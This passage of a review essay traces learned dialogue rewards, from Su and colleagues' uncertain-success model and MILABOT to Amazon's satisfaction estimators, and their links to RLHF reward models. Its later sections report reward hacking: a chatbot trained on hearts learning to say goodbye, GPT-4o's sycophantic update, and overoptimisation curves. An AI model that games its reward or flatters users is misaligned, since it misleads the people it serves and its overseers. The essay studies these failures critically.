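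A Gaussian process, the kind of model that GP-SARSA uses, then predicts success from d. For a new call it gives a mean μ and a variance σ² for a hidden score, based on the labelled calls nearby, and converts them into a probability of success:

p = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model also allows for noise in the labels, so that one careless answer can't overturn the evidence of many similar calls.

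The system asks the caller if p lies between 0.15 and 0.85. Suppose μ = 1.5. If the labelled data includes many similar calls and σ = 0.5, then p = Φ(1.34) = 0.91, so the system counts the call as a success without asking. If the data includes few similar calls and σ = 2, then p = Φ(0.67) = 0.75, so the system asks the caller whether they found everything they were looking for. It adds the call to the labelled data with the caller's answer as the label, and the answer also determines whether the policy gets the 20 points for success. At first the system asks about every call, and the range narrows over the first 50 calls.

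The reward model learns from the current policy's dialogues. When the policy starts to produce calls with embeddings unlike any labelled before, μ moves towards 0 and p towards 0.5, which triggers a question. Su and colleagues' rule only determines whether to ask about a call that has just ended. Burchfiel (2016) proves in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* that a more ambitious version, finding a policy that produces the most informative behaviour for an expert to score, is computationally intractable in general.

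Across three policies with 850 calls each, the system asked the caller in 454 of 2,550 calls, or about 150 per policy. It did not ask in the other 2,096 calls (82%). The table shows how often callers reported success during training, with one standard error.

| Source of the success label | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's answer, if it matched the assigned task | 85.0% (±2.1) | not tested |
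| Network trained on simulated calls | 89.0% (±1.8) | not tested |
| Caller's answer after every call | 90.7% (±1.7) | 87.1% (±1.0) |
| Reward model, asking when unsure | 91.7% (±1.6) | 90.9% (±0.9) |

Asking callers less often did not hurt performance up to call 500 and seemed to help afterwards. Su and colleagues attribute this to the noise model, which smooths over callers' inconsistent answers. The later difference is statistically significant, but the standard errors were calculated as if the calls were independent, although they came from only three policies per reward.

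The model predicts the caller's report of success, not the quality of the interaction. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a reward focused on success may be too simple for many commercial systems. Callers sometimes reported success after forgetting part of the task, as in the group's earlier trials.

### Failures that triggered no question

For the 2,096 calls on which the system relied on its own prediction, Su and colleagues compared that prediction with the caller's answer. This tested the reward model on dialogues produced by the policy it was training. None of the interaction-quality studies reported such a call-by-call check.

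| Caller's report | Calls | Share that the model got right |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1,892 | 100% |
| Failure | 204 | 52% |

The model was right in 95% of calls, but labelling every call a success would have been right in 90%. The policy wrongly received 20 points for each of about 98 failed calls. Su and colleagues attribute the model's weakness at detecting failures to a lack of failed calls to learn from, since the policy soon succeeded most of the time. Failures therefore become harder to detect as the policy improves.

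The rule for asking can't correct these errors directly. In all 98 calls the model put the probability of success above 0.85, so the system didn't ask for feedback and the model received no label. If the model confidently classified some kind of failure as success, the policy could keep repeating that failure without ever triggering a question. The embedding adds to the risk because Su and colleagues kept it fixed after pre-training. If two kinds of call have similar values across the embedding's 64 dimensions, the Gaussian process can't distinguish them or detect that one is new.

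There is no sign that the policies learned to exploit failures the model missed. Exploitation should have made missed failures more common, but callers reported success about as often after call 500 as before. However, Su and colleagues didn't test for exploitation directly. They report missed failures only as a total over all 850 calls per policy, so readers can't tell whether they became more common, and they don't report how often the finished policies completed the assigned task. Asking a random one in twenty callers whether the call had succeeded when the model was sure of the outcome would have added about 35 questions per policy and given a running estimate of how often the model was confidently wrong.

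## Learned quality rewards in Alexa systems

Until 2017, live experiments with learned rewards used at most a few thousand calls, mostly from people paid to make them. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had millions of users who talked to it for their own reasons, and some of them then began using systems trained on learned rewards.

### A chatbot with 22 sources of replies

In 2016 Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a competition for universities to build a program that could chat about popular topics such as films, sport and politics. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, the entry from Montreal. Its users had no task to complete, so task success could not serve as a reward, but Alexa asked them to rate the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end.

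MILABOT collects suggestions for each reply from up to 22 response models, which include simple templates, web search and neural networks. For example, when a user mentions having two rabbits, the suggestions include a fact about the names for male and female rabbits, a question about love at first sight, and "bye doggie". A few replies, such as the answer to a question about the bot's name, take priority. Otherwise the policy picks one of the suggestions.

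Mechanical Turk workers supplied the first training data. They read the last few utterances of a recorded conversation and rated four possible replies from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (excellent), which produced nearly 200,000 ratings. Serban and colleagues noticed that the workers overrated generic replies, which may be acceptable once but annoy users when the system keeps using them. A policy trained on these ratings could have learned to answer everything with small talk, so the team lowered some ratings by hand. For example, they changed every 5 to a 4 for four response models whose replies were mostly generic.

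A neural network, called the crowd model here, then learned to predict the workers' ratings from 1,458 features of the conversation and the reply. On held-out replies, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the ratings. A policy that always chose the reply with the highest predicted rating avoided many of the worst replies, but about 46% of the replies it chose were poor or very poor.

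A good rating for each reply doesn't guarantee that the user will like the whole conversation, so the team also trained a user-score model, a linear regression that predicts the user's final score from any turn. The team had only 4,340 scored conversations to work with, and the model predicted badly. On held-out conversations, the rank correlation was 0.19, and the mean squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always guessing the average.

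The user-score model had another weakness for choosing replies. Most of its 23 features describe the user's last utterance or the length of the conversation so far, which are the same for every suggested reply. In a linear model, these features add the same amount to every reply's score, so they can't affect the ranking. The features that differ are mainly the crowd model's predictions and the length of the reply. The user-score model could therefore do little more than adjust the crowd model's ranking.

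### Six policies and their users

Serban and colleagues compared six policies on Alexa users in the summer of 2017. Two of them used the user-score model. One learned to predict the model's output for each candidate reply and picked the reply with the highest prediction. The other used the model's scores as rewards for REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, and was trained on recorded conversations. A third policy used REINFORCE with the users' actual scores, spread evenly over the turns of each conversation. In both REINFORCE policies, the reward for a reply was zero if the user reacted negatively to it.

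The remaining learned policies relied on the crowd model. One chose the reply with the highest predicted rating. The other used the predicted rating as the reward for Q-learning, a method similar to SARSA, in a simulation. The simulator draws a recorded conversation, the policy picks a reply, and a network predicts the type of the user's next utterance (for example, a question in a negative tone). The simulator then continues from a random recorded conversation that ends with this type of utterance. The types don't depend on the topic, so a conversation about films may continue as one about pets.

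The sixth policy was a hand-written rule that used a question-answering service where possible and a template chatbot otherwise. Alexa assigned users to the policies at random. Each policy received about 200 scores, and the table gives the averages with 95% confidence intervals.

| Policy | What it learned from | Average user score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | nothing | 2.86 (±0.22) |
| Highest predicted rating | crowd model | 2.80 (±0.21) |
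| Q-learning in simulation | crowd model as reward | 3.15 (±0.20) |
| REINFORCE | users' actual scores | 2.86 (±0.21) |
| Highest predicted user score | user-score model | 2.74 (±0.21) |
| REINFORCE with learned reward | user-score model as reward | 2.84 (±0.23) |

Both policies trained on the user-score model scored slightly below the hand-written rule, although with these margins of error a modest gain or loss remains possible. REINFORCE did about as well with actual user scores as with the model's predictions of them.

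The winning policy used the learned reward based on crowd ratings. Serban and colleagues report that it was significantly better than every other policy, but they used a one-sided test. Its lead of 0.29 over the hand-written rule has a margin of error of about 0.30, so it just misses the usual two-sided threshold. Some of that lead is also likely to be luck, because the policy was the best of six.

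Two further live tests compared only the Q-learning policy and the REINFORCE policy trained on actual scores. Q-learning scored 2.92 and REINFORCE 3.06 in the second test, and they scored 3.06 and 3.03 in the third. The precision-weighted average difference across all three tests is almost exactly zero (±0.13). Serban and colleagues suggest that the audience had changed, with fewer children and higher expectations after the summer holidays. This may be true, but a lucky result in the first test would explain the pattern just as well.

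They also write that both policies outperformed the others from the first test, but they warn that scores from different periods aren't comparable, and the later tests didn't include those other policies. So only the first test provides evidence that any learned policy beat the hand-written rule.

The Q-learning policy shows little sign of having exploited errors in the crowd model. In simulation, its average learned reward was −0.15 per turn on a scale from −2 to 2, the same as that of the policy that always chose the response with the highest predicted rating. If users did prefer the Q-learning policy, a higher learned reward doesn't explain why. It chose more facts, news-related comments and questions, and fewer generic replies, which users may have preferred for reasons that the crowd ratings didn't capture.

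Because the average reward per turn was negative, a policy could also raise its total by ending the conversation sooner. The Q-learning policy's live conversations were shorter than those of the other policy based on the crowd model (30 utterances against 35), but the difference is well within the margin of error.

*The Bottleneck Simulator* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) later proved bounds on how far this kind of simplified simulation can distort the estimated value of an action. The bounds assume a known reward function, so they cover errors in predicting what the user will do next but not errors in a learned reward.

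### Rating one response at a time

MILABOT's crowd workers rated replies in small talk, but most people use Alexa for tasks, often several unrelated ones in a row, such as playing music, cancelling an appointment and checking the weather. An IQ rating suits these sessions poorly because it covers the whole dialogue so far. If the music plays but the appointment stays in the calendar, it isn't clear how much the success of the first request should affect the rating of the second.

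At Amazon, Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, introduced Response Quality, which rates each response separately. Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019), in *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, give the fuller account, with this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
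|---|---|
| 1, terrible | The system fails to understand and fulfil the request |
| 2, bad | It understands the request but doesn't satisfy it in any way |
| 3, OK | It satisfies part of the request or explains how the user can get the rest |
| 4, good | It satisfies the request, but with unnecessary information or extra turns |
| 5, excellent | It satisfies the request completely and efficiently |

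Annotators listen to the audio and may use what happens next. If the user repeats the request, for example, the previous response probably failed.

To compare the two schemes, eight users worked through 30 set goals and rated the system at each turn. They judged each response for half the goals and the interaction so far for the other half. Three annotators then rated the first set of sessions for Response Quality, and three others rated the second set for IQ. The Response Quality ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 between annotators and 0.76 with the users' ratings. For IQ, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.32.

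IQ raters had reached an agreement of 0.72 on the Let's Go bus calls, so mixed sessions were probably a large part of the problem. The IQ annotators at Amazon also had to mark where one goal ended and the next began, and they hardly agreed on this (κ = 0.16). Response Quality doesn't require annotators to mark these boundaries. It is also easier to rate, because a request to play a song usually either works or doesn't. Three novice annotators still reached 0.75 on a separate set of 400 turns.

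The estimator learned from 30,500 rated turns in 26 domains, nine-tenths of them from domains that treat each request independently. The best model, which combines many small decision trees, had a correlation of about 0.79 with the annotators' ratings on new turns from these domains. On 200 turns from an application absent from the training data, the correlation was 0.67, which is respectable for a new domain. However, the estimator relied heavily there on a feature that detects phrases such as "sorry" and "I don't know" in the system's response. Without that feature, the correlation fell to 0.50.

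A policy could easily exploit this feature by failing without an apology. Another feature measures how many words the response shares with the request, so repeating the user's words might also raise the policy's reward. For example, a system asked to cancel a 7 p.m. event could leave it in the calendar and reply, "Your 7 p.m. event is a park visit." That reply repeats words from the request and contains no apology. The estimator also checks whether the user's next request rephrases the first, which offers some protection because the policy has less control over what the user says.

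### An estimator without a policy

Both 2019 papers present the estimator as a possible reward for reinforcement learning and end with plans to try it, but neither trained a policy. Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) again name policy learning as a purpose in *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, but they did not train a policy either. The high correlations therefore apply only to conversations with existing Alexa systems.

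The papers also leave open how to combine ratings of single responses into a reward for a whole conversation. Adding them up would favour long conversations, since two responses rated 4 would total more than one rated 5. Averaging them would let a few easy successes offset a serious failure.

The 2020 paper offers a partial answer, because its network predicts the user's rating of the whole dialogue as well as the quality of each response. The network uses attention to weight the turns, and in one example the failed turns get more weight than the successful ones. On dialogues from two Alexa systems and 28 domains, its predictions correlated at 0.70 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.63 for an older model that used the average estimated Response Quality. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the improvement is uncertain.

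Some of the remaining error comes from differences between users. In one of the paper's examples, a system fails to book a restaurant and offers no alternative. The user still rates the dialogue 4, but the network predicts 2.3. Bodigutla and colleagues left these differences for later work. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* accounts for them by giving its estimator a record of each user's past ratings.

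### Choosing which skill answers

Amazon did train a policy on estimated satisfaction for a narrower decision, which skill should handle a request. A skill is a component that does one kind of job, such as weather, shopping or music. Several skills may be able to respond, and the user's meaning may be unclear. *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee, Nam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "show me wildlife photography", which the existing router sent to shopping and the new one sent to a photo gallery.

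They treat each choice as a contextual bandit problem, in which the system chooses an action and receives an immediate reward, without planning for later turns. The reward combines user feedback with the output of learned models, but the paper doesn't give the formula. For the satisfaction part, it cites Kachuee, Yuan and colleagues (2020), *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Efficient User Satisfaction Prediction in Conversational Agents*.

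Their satisfaction model was trained on about 891,000 real sessions, each with one turn that an annotator had marked as satisfying or dissatisfying. To judge a turn, the model also uses up to two turns before it and two after. For example, if the system can't find "clock" and the user then asks for "clocks", the first response counts as dissatisfying. If the user listens to a song for a minute, the response that played it counts as satisfying. Before training on the labels, the network learned to distinguish real unlabelled sessions from fakes that paired a request with a response from elsewhere.

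The routing policy learns from logs of the previous policy's decisions. For each logged request x, action a and reward r, the basic method estimates the new policy's reward as

r · Π_new(a | x) / Π_old(a | x),

where Π is the probability that a policy takes the action. Suppose the old router sent a certain request to the photo gallery only 1% of the time, and the satisfaction model approved. For a new router that always makes this choice, that one result counts 100 times. If the user just got lucky, or the satisfaction model was wrong, the error counts 100 times as well.

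### Limits on how much a new router may change

Kachuee and colleagues worried that a new router could suddenly break requests that used to work. It might improve average performance while handling rare kinds of request worse, or it might try too many alternatives. Because the router learns from logs, a bad choice would stay in place until the next update. In *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, Kachuee and Lee (2022) add that users may lose trust, and that shopping mistakes cost the company revenue.

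Both papers measure how closely a new policy follows the current one by

agreement = 1 − ½ Σ_a |Π_new(a | x) − Π_old(a | x)|.

If the old router chose between two skills with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new one uses 0.7 and 0.3, the absolute differences sum to 0.4 and the agreement is 80%.

The first method combines two models, one trained to raise the reward and one trained to copy the current router. For each kind of request, it sends just enough traffic to the copy to reach a minimum level of agreement. If the reward-trained model agrees with the current router 80% of the time and the minimum is 90%, the share for the copy is

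(0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5.

Half the requests then follow the old behaviour and the other half agree with it 80% of the time, which gives 90% overall.

Kachuee and colleagues tested this with about 6 million customers and a new model every week for four weeks. The average reward rose above the old router's and generally improved from one model to the next, though the fourth did slightly worse than the third. An estimate from the logs had predicted that drop, but it was small enough that the model still passed the automatic checks before release. If a model fails those checks, the system cancels the release and a person investigates.

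Kachuee and Lee instead built the limits into training, with a penalty whenever agreement leaves a permitted range. This lets designers set a range for each domain. One of their configurations looks like this:

| Domain | Minimum agreement | Maximum agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Home automation, shopping, notifications | 99% | 100% |
| Music | 90% | 97% |
| Knowledge questions | 80% | 95% |
| All others | 98% | 100% |

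The maximum promotes exploration. For knowledge questions, the router should change at least 5% of its behaviour, even if the logs contain no clear improvement.

The live test used a simpler rule, requiring at least 99% agreement everywhere. The new method raised the reward by 0.19% compared with the existing router, a small but statistically significant gain, and kept agreement at 99.1%. The older two-model method, tested in a separate week, changed the reward by −0.01% and missed the target, with 98.1% agreement.

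Both papers again measured success by the reward that had trained the policy. With millions of users, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it shows that users were more satisfied only if the reward was accurate on the roughly 1% of decisions that had changed. A user who makes no further request may have got what they wanted or may have given up, so a router could raise its reward by favouring skills that fail without prompting a second attempt. Neither paper discusses this possibility or reports human labels for a sample of the rerouted requests.

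The limits would contain such a problem but not detect it. If a router may change only 1% of its decisions in an update, the damage it can do before the next update is limited, whether the cause is a bad estimate or a flaw in the satisfaction model. Developers of language models often penalise departures from a starting model for similar reasons. But Amazon's limits apply to each update, and the reference point moves with each one. If every weekly update changed a different 1% of decisions, about half of all decisions would have changed after a year, even though each update stayed within the limit.

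## How far this work anticipated reward models for language models

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT learn part of their behaviour in much the same way as the dialogue policies did. People judge samples of a model's output, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce output that the reward model scores highly. Dialogue researchers had trained policies on learned rewards several years before anyone tried this on a large language model, but the later researchers' reference lists mostly suggest that they did not take the idea from dialogue research.

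### Two entries in a list of ten

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained game-playing programs and simulated robots on rewards learned from human comparisons. They cite Sugiyama and colleagues (2012) and El Asri and colleagues (2016), but only in a list of ten works on learning from human ratings or rankings. They credit their basic approach to Akrour and colleagues, who had learned from preferences on small control problems, and their way of asking for feedback to Wilson and colleagues. Their reference list includes no paper on interaction quality (IQ) and omits the 2016 live-caller system by Su and colleagues.

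The acknowledgements thank Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, two of El Asri's co-authors, for reading drafts. This contact may be how El Asri's paper got onto the list, but it is weak evidence that the dialogue work shaped the method, because people usually read drafts after the method exists.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues then applied the method of Christiano and colleagues to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their related-work section covers several dialogue experiments, including one in which Yi and colleagues fine-tuned dialogue models with rewards learned from people, but none of the interaction-quality work.

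Different researchers have since cited the two lines of dialogue research. *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2024) still cites Sugiyama and El Asri alongside Christiano, and *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) includes a paper Pietquin co-wrote on training dialogue systems with human advice. The IQ papers are cited in work on dialogue quality and dialogue policies, such as papers by Bodigutla and colleagues at Amazon and by Rojas-Barahona.

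There is no documented evidence that the IQ rewards influenced the reward models of language models, though a missing citation doesn't prove that nobody had read the work. The resemblance is easy to explain, because both groups had a task whose success no program could check but people could recognise.

The designs compare as follows. The column for Su and colleagues describes their live-caller system.

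| | IQ reward | Su and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Each exchange, from 1 to 5 | Whether the call succeeded | Which of two clips is better | Which of four texts is best |
| Who judges | Three students | The callers | Mostly contractors | Contractors |
| What the reward model reads | 16 features | 74 numbers per turn | Game frames, or robot states and actions | The full text |
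| When the judgement pays out | End of call | End of call | Every step | End of text |
| New labels during training? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in some runs |
| Penalty for leaving the starting policy? | No | No | No | Yes |

### Learning from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of the program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They had found that people compare more consistently than they score, which is also why Sugiyama and colleagues had learned from the order of ratings. The reward model r turns the rewards in each clip into a prediction:

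P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A. The loss for one comparison is −log P, with P the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice.

Suppose the model gives A 2 points and B 1 point. It then predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31, and if the person picks B, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, so it widens A's lead in the first case and narrows it in the second. If A leads by only 0.1 points and the person picks A, the loss is still 0.64. In Sugiyama's method it would have been zero.

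The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 points to every reward changes no prediction. Because the rewards have no natural zero, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to an average of 0 before using them. An IQ score of 4 has a label, and the fixed scale let Ultes and colleagues give one step of quality the same weight as five turns. With rewards learned from comparisons, the designer has to find such a weighting by trial. *SDiaReward* (2026), a reward model for spoken conversations trained on pairwise preferences, had a related problem, as its absolute scores shifted from one domain to another.

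Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons make a better reward than scores by replacing the human judge with a program that knew the true reward. On the robotics tasks, learning from the program's comparisons worked much better than learning from its exact scores, because the size of the rewards varied widely. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better. Interaction-quality ratings run only from 1 to 5, so the robotics result may have little bearing on them.

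Asking people to compare texts didn't eliminate disagreement either. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% expected by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.47. They agreed with the contractors on 38% of choices about sentiment and 46% of choices about summaries, or kappas of 0.17 and 0.28. The IQ raters' kappa was 0.31. The tasks differ too much to rank these figures, but the labels behind the first language-model rewards were evidently no more consistent than those behind the IQ estimators, though there were more of them, up to 60,000.

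### Sixteen features or the whole text

Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model from the language model itself, GPT-2, which had already learned to predict text from millions of web pages. They gave it a new output layer that produces one number. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model was good enough to train a policy whose vivid descriptions people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

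Starting from a pretrained language model was probably the largest practical difference from the IQ work. Rojas-Barahona's estimator also took the words of a dialogue as input, but it was trained mostly on bus calls and failed as a reward for restaurant dialogues. A pretrained network relies less on hand-picked features to transfer from one subject to another.

Measures of how a conversation unfolds may still be useful. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, from Google DeepMind, comes closest to a modern IQ estimator. It used about 2,100 conversations with an assistant, each rated by its user on a five-point scale. One model received only measures of timing, repetition and how far the conversation wandered. Given two conversations with different ratings, it picked the higher-rated one 68% of the time. A language model given the full transcripts was right 70% of the time, and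 a combination of the two was right 80% of the time.

Some of the useful measures were already familiar from work on spoken dialogue systems. Each extra turn was associated with a rating about 0.08 points lower, and assistants that repeated themselves also got lower ratings. The comparison somewhat favours the features, because the model using them was trained on users' ratings, whereas the language model was prompted. The features also include the distance between the replies and the user's written goal, which the IQ estimators never had. The test used finished conversations, and no policy was trained on the result. A policy trained this way could learn to word each apology differently, which would lower its repetition score without making it more useful.

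### Fresh labels

Christiano and colleagues gave the policy a predicted reward at every step, not just at the end, assuming that a person's preference depends on the sum of these rewards. El Asri and colleagues had made the same assumption about callers' scores. A reward at every step can speed up learning. Robots trained with 1,400 comparisons did slightly better on average than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. Ziegler and colleagues went back to one judgement per output, so the method did not need step rewards to work for language.

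Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the policy learned, and these fresh labels mattered. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. This happened because the reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part.

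Ziegler and colleagues tested whether a reward model for text needs fresh labels as the policy changes. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time over one whose reward model was frozen after training on only the original model's output. For continuing a story in a cheerful or vivid style, fresh labels made no difference. A frozen reward model may therefore have been good enough in the easier restaurant simulations, but nobody working with IQ ran this comparison.

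### Staying near the starting policy

The other safeguard is a penalty. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy π on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)],

where x is the prompt, y is the text that the policy writes, r is the reward model's score and ρ is the language model before this training. The fraction compares how probable the text is under the new policy and under the old one. If the new policy makes a text 100 times as probable and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46 points. Texts whose probability hasn't changed cost nothing. Averaged over the policy's own output, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

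Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty: it keeps the output varied, keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid, and keeps the text coherent, which the style judgements didn't cover. They took the idea from Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in dialogue in 2019, so the penalty has a documented link to dialogue research, though not to the IQ work. Amazon's limits on its skill router served a similar purpose.

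GP-SARSA trained the IQ policies from scratch, so they had no earlier policy to stay close to. They also needed the penalty less, because Ultes gave the policy only 16 to 25 actions, depending on the domain, and templates supplied the wording. With 25 actions, a six-turn call has about 244 million possible sequences of system actions. Ziegler's style policies wrote 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows roughly 10^113 different texts. Some of those texts are almost certainly nonsense that the reward model would score highly. A dialogue policy could ask pointless questions or name the wrong hotel, but it couldn't produce gibberish.

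Training runs were also much shorter. Most IQ policies learned from 1,000 dialogues, and the longest run used 40,000, while Ziegler and colleagues used two million texts per run.

### When the score rises and quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before it gets worse, and later work built on their curves. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller "proxy" models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

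The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, and

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

where best-of-n means writing n answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. In both formulas α reflects the early gain and β the damage. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty above.) For best-of-n the peak lies at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score climbs to 2.5 at d = 5 and is back at zero by d = 10. Gao and colleagues had chosen the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still held.

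The fall in the gold score is more informative than its levelling off. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent random noise, hard optimisation would partly select for noise that happened to be high. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score but, under fairly mild assumptions, would never fall. Since it did fall, the proxy must have had another kind of error, such as errors that depend on what the policy does. An IQ estimator that overrates calls in which the system confirms too often would have such an error.

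Proxy reward models trained on more comparisons led to better gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. That threshold applies to networks that read text, so it doesn't mean that 200 rated bus calls were too few for a support vector machine with 16 inputs.

In this set-up, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't give a higher gold score at the same KL distance from the starting model. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings, but it casts some doubt on the view that the penalty makes these rewards usable.

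Nobody drew such a curve for an IQ estimator. Ultes and Maier's run of 40,000 dialogues came closest, but it shows unstable learning more than over-optimisation. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they didn't need a gold model to check whether the caller got the right restaurant, because a simulated caller's goal is known exactly, though knowing the goal would not have shown whether the call was pleasant.

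*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits them. Correcting for answer length, a well-known cue, didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse. This suggests that deleting the repeated-question features might not fix an IQ estimator.

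Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the damage from optimizing a proxy reward depends on the amount of preference data and on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, their law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Their reference is still a model, like Gao's, so the curves describe how a policy exploits a proxy's imitation of the gold model and don't capture errors that the gold model shares with its proxies.

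Other researchers are trying to build reward models that account for uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) attributes over-optimisation partly to the standard model's single, overconfident score. Su and colleagues' reward model already estimated its own uncertainty in 2016, but it still misjudged many failed calls with high confidence.

### Hearts

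Ultes and colleagues wanted a reward that reflected the user's view. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, make much the same argument against hired annotators, without citing the IQ work. Unlike Ultes and colleagues, they had access to Meta's chatbot and its users, who give a heart to about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. They then used it, along with reward models for helpfulness and safety and a KL penalty, to train a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

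They compared three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart at the end of a nice chat, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to get one. As a result, the policy learned to say goodbye. In one example, the user types gibberish and the model with the highest weight repeatedly says goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

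This is a much clearer case of exploiting a cue than anything in the IQ experiments. Han and colleagues found the cue in the training data, counted the behaviour before and after, and showed that the behaviour became more frequent as the weight on the reward increased, whereas none of the IQ studies did all three.

But the goodbyes explain little of the gain. If the extra 2.1% of replies with "bye" got hearts at twice the usual rate, the overall rate would rise by about 2%, compared with the 28% observed. Most of the rest presumably came from the more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues describe as the most visible change. Users did give more hearts, so the reward model was broadly right about what it had learned to predict, but a heart doesn't necessarily mean that the user was helped. Han and colleagues also say their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.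 Spoken dialogue systems have a similar problem, since a call can go smoothly even when the system recommends the wrong restaurant.

Before this training, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. None of those versions had learned directly from the reward model, so this correlation could not have revealed the goodbyes.

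### Thumbs

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

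Before OpenAI released the new version of GPT-4o, offline tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to release the model based on the users' response. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

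OpenAI's user trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. User approval was therefore part of both the reward and the test, much as one interaction-quality estimator supplied both the reward and the score. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 against judging a policy with the same pool of people who labelled its training data. Their summarisers learned to copy whole sentences, and the labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people, perhaps because they used copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

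This makes the satisfaction ratings from Ultes and colleagues' paid callers a little less reassuring, although a flattering chatbot can mislead users more easily than a restaurant system with 20 possible actions can.

### Reward models that listen

Recent work applies reward models to speech again, now for models that take in audio and answer in audio. In *WavReward*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to score a single exchange from the audio of the user's utterance and the reply. It gives 1 point for irrelevant or wrong content, 3 for good content in the wrong tone of voice, and 5 if both content and tone fit. The paper uses IQ to mean intelligence quotient, not interaction quality. GPT-4 wrote the dialogues, speech synthesisers voiced most of them, and five experts checked and corrected the 30,000 samples.

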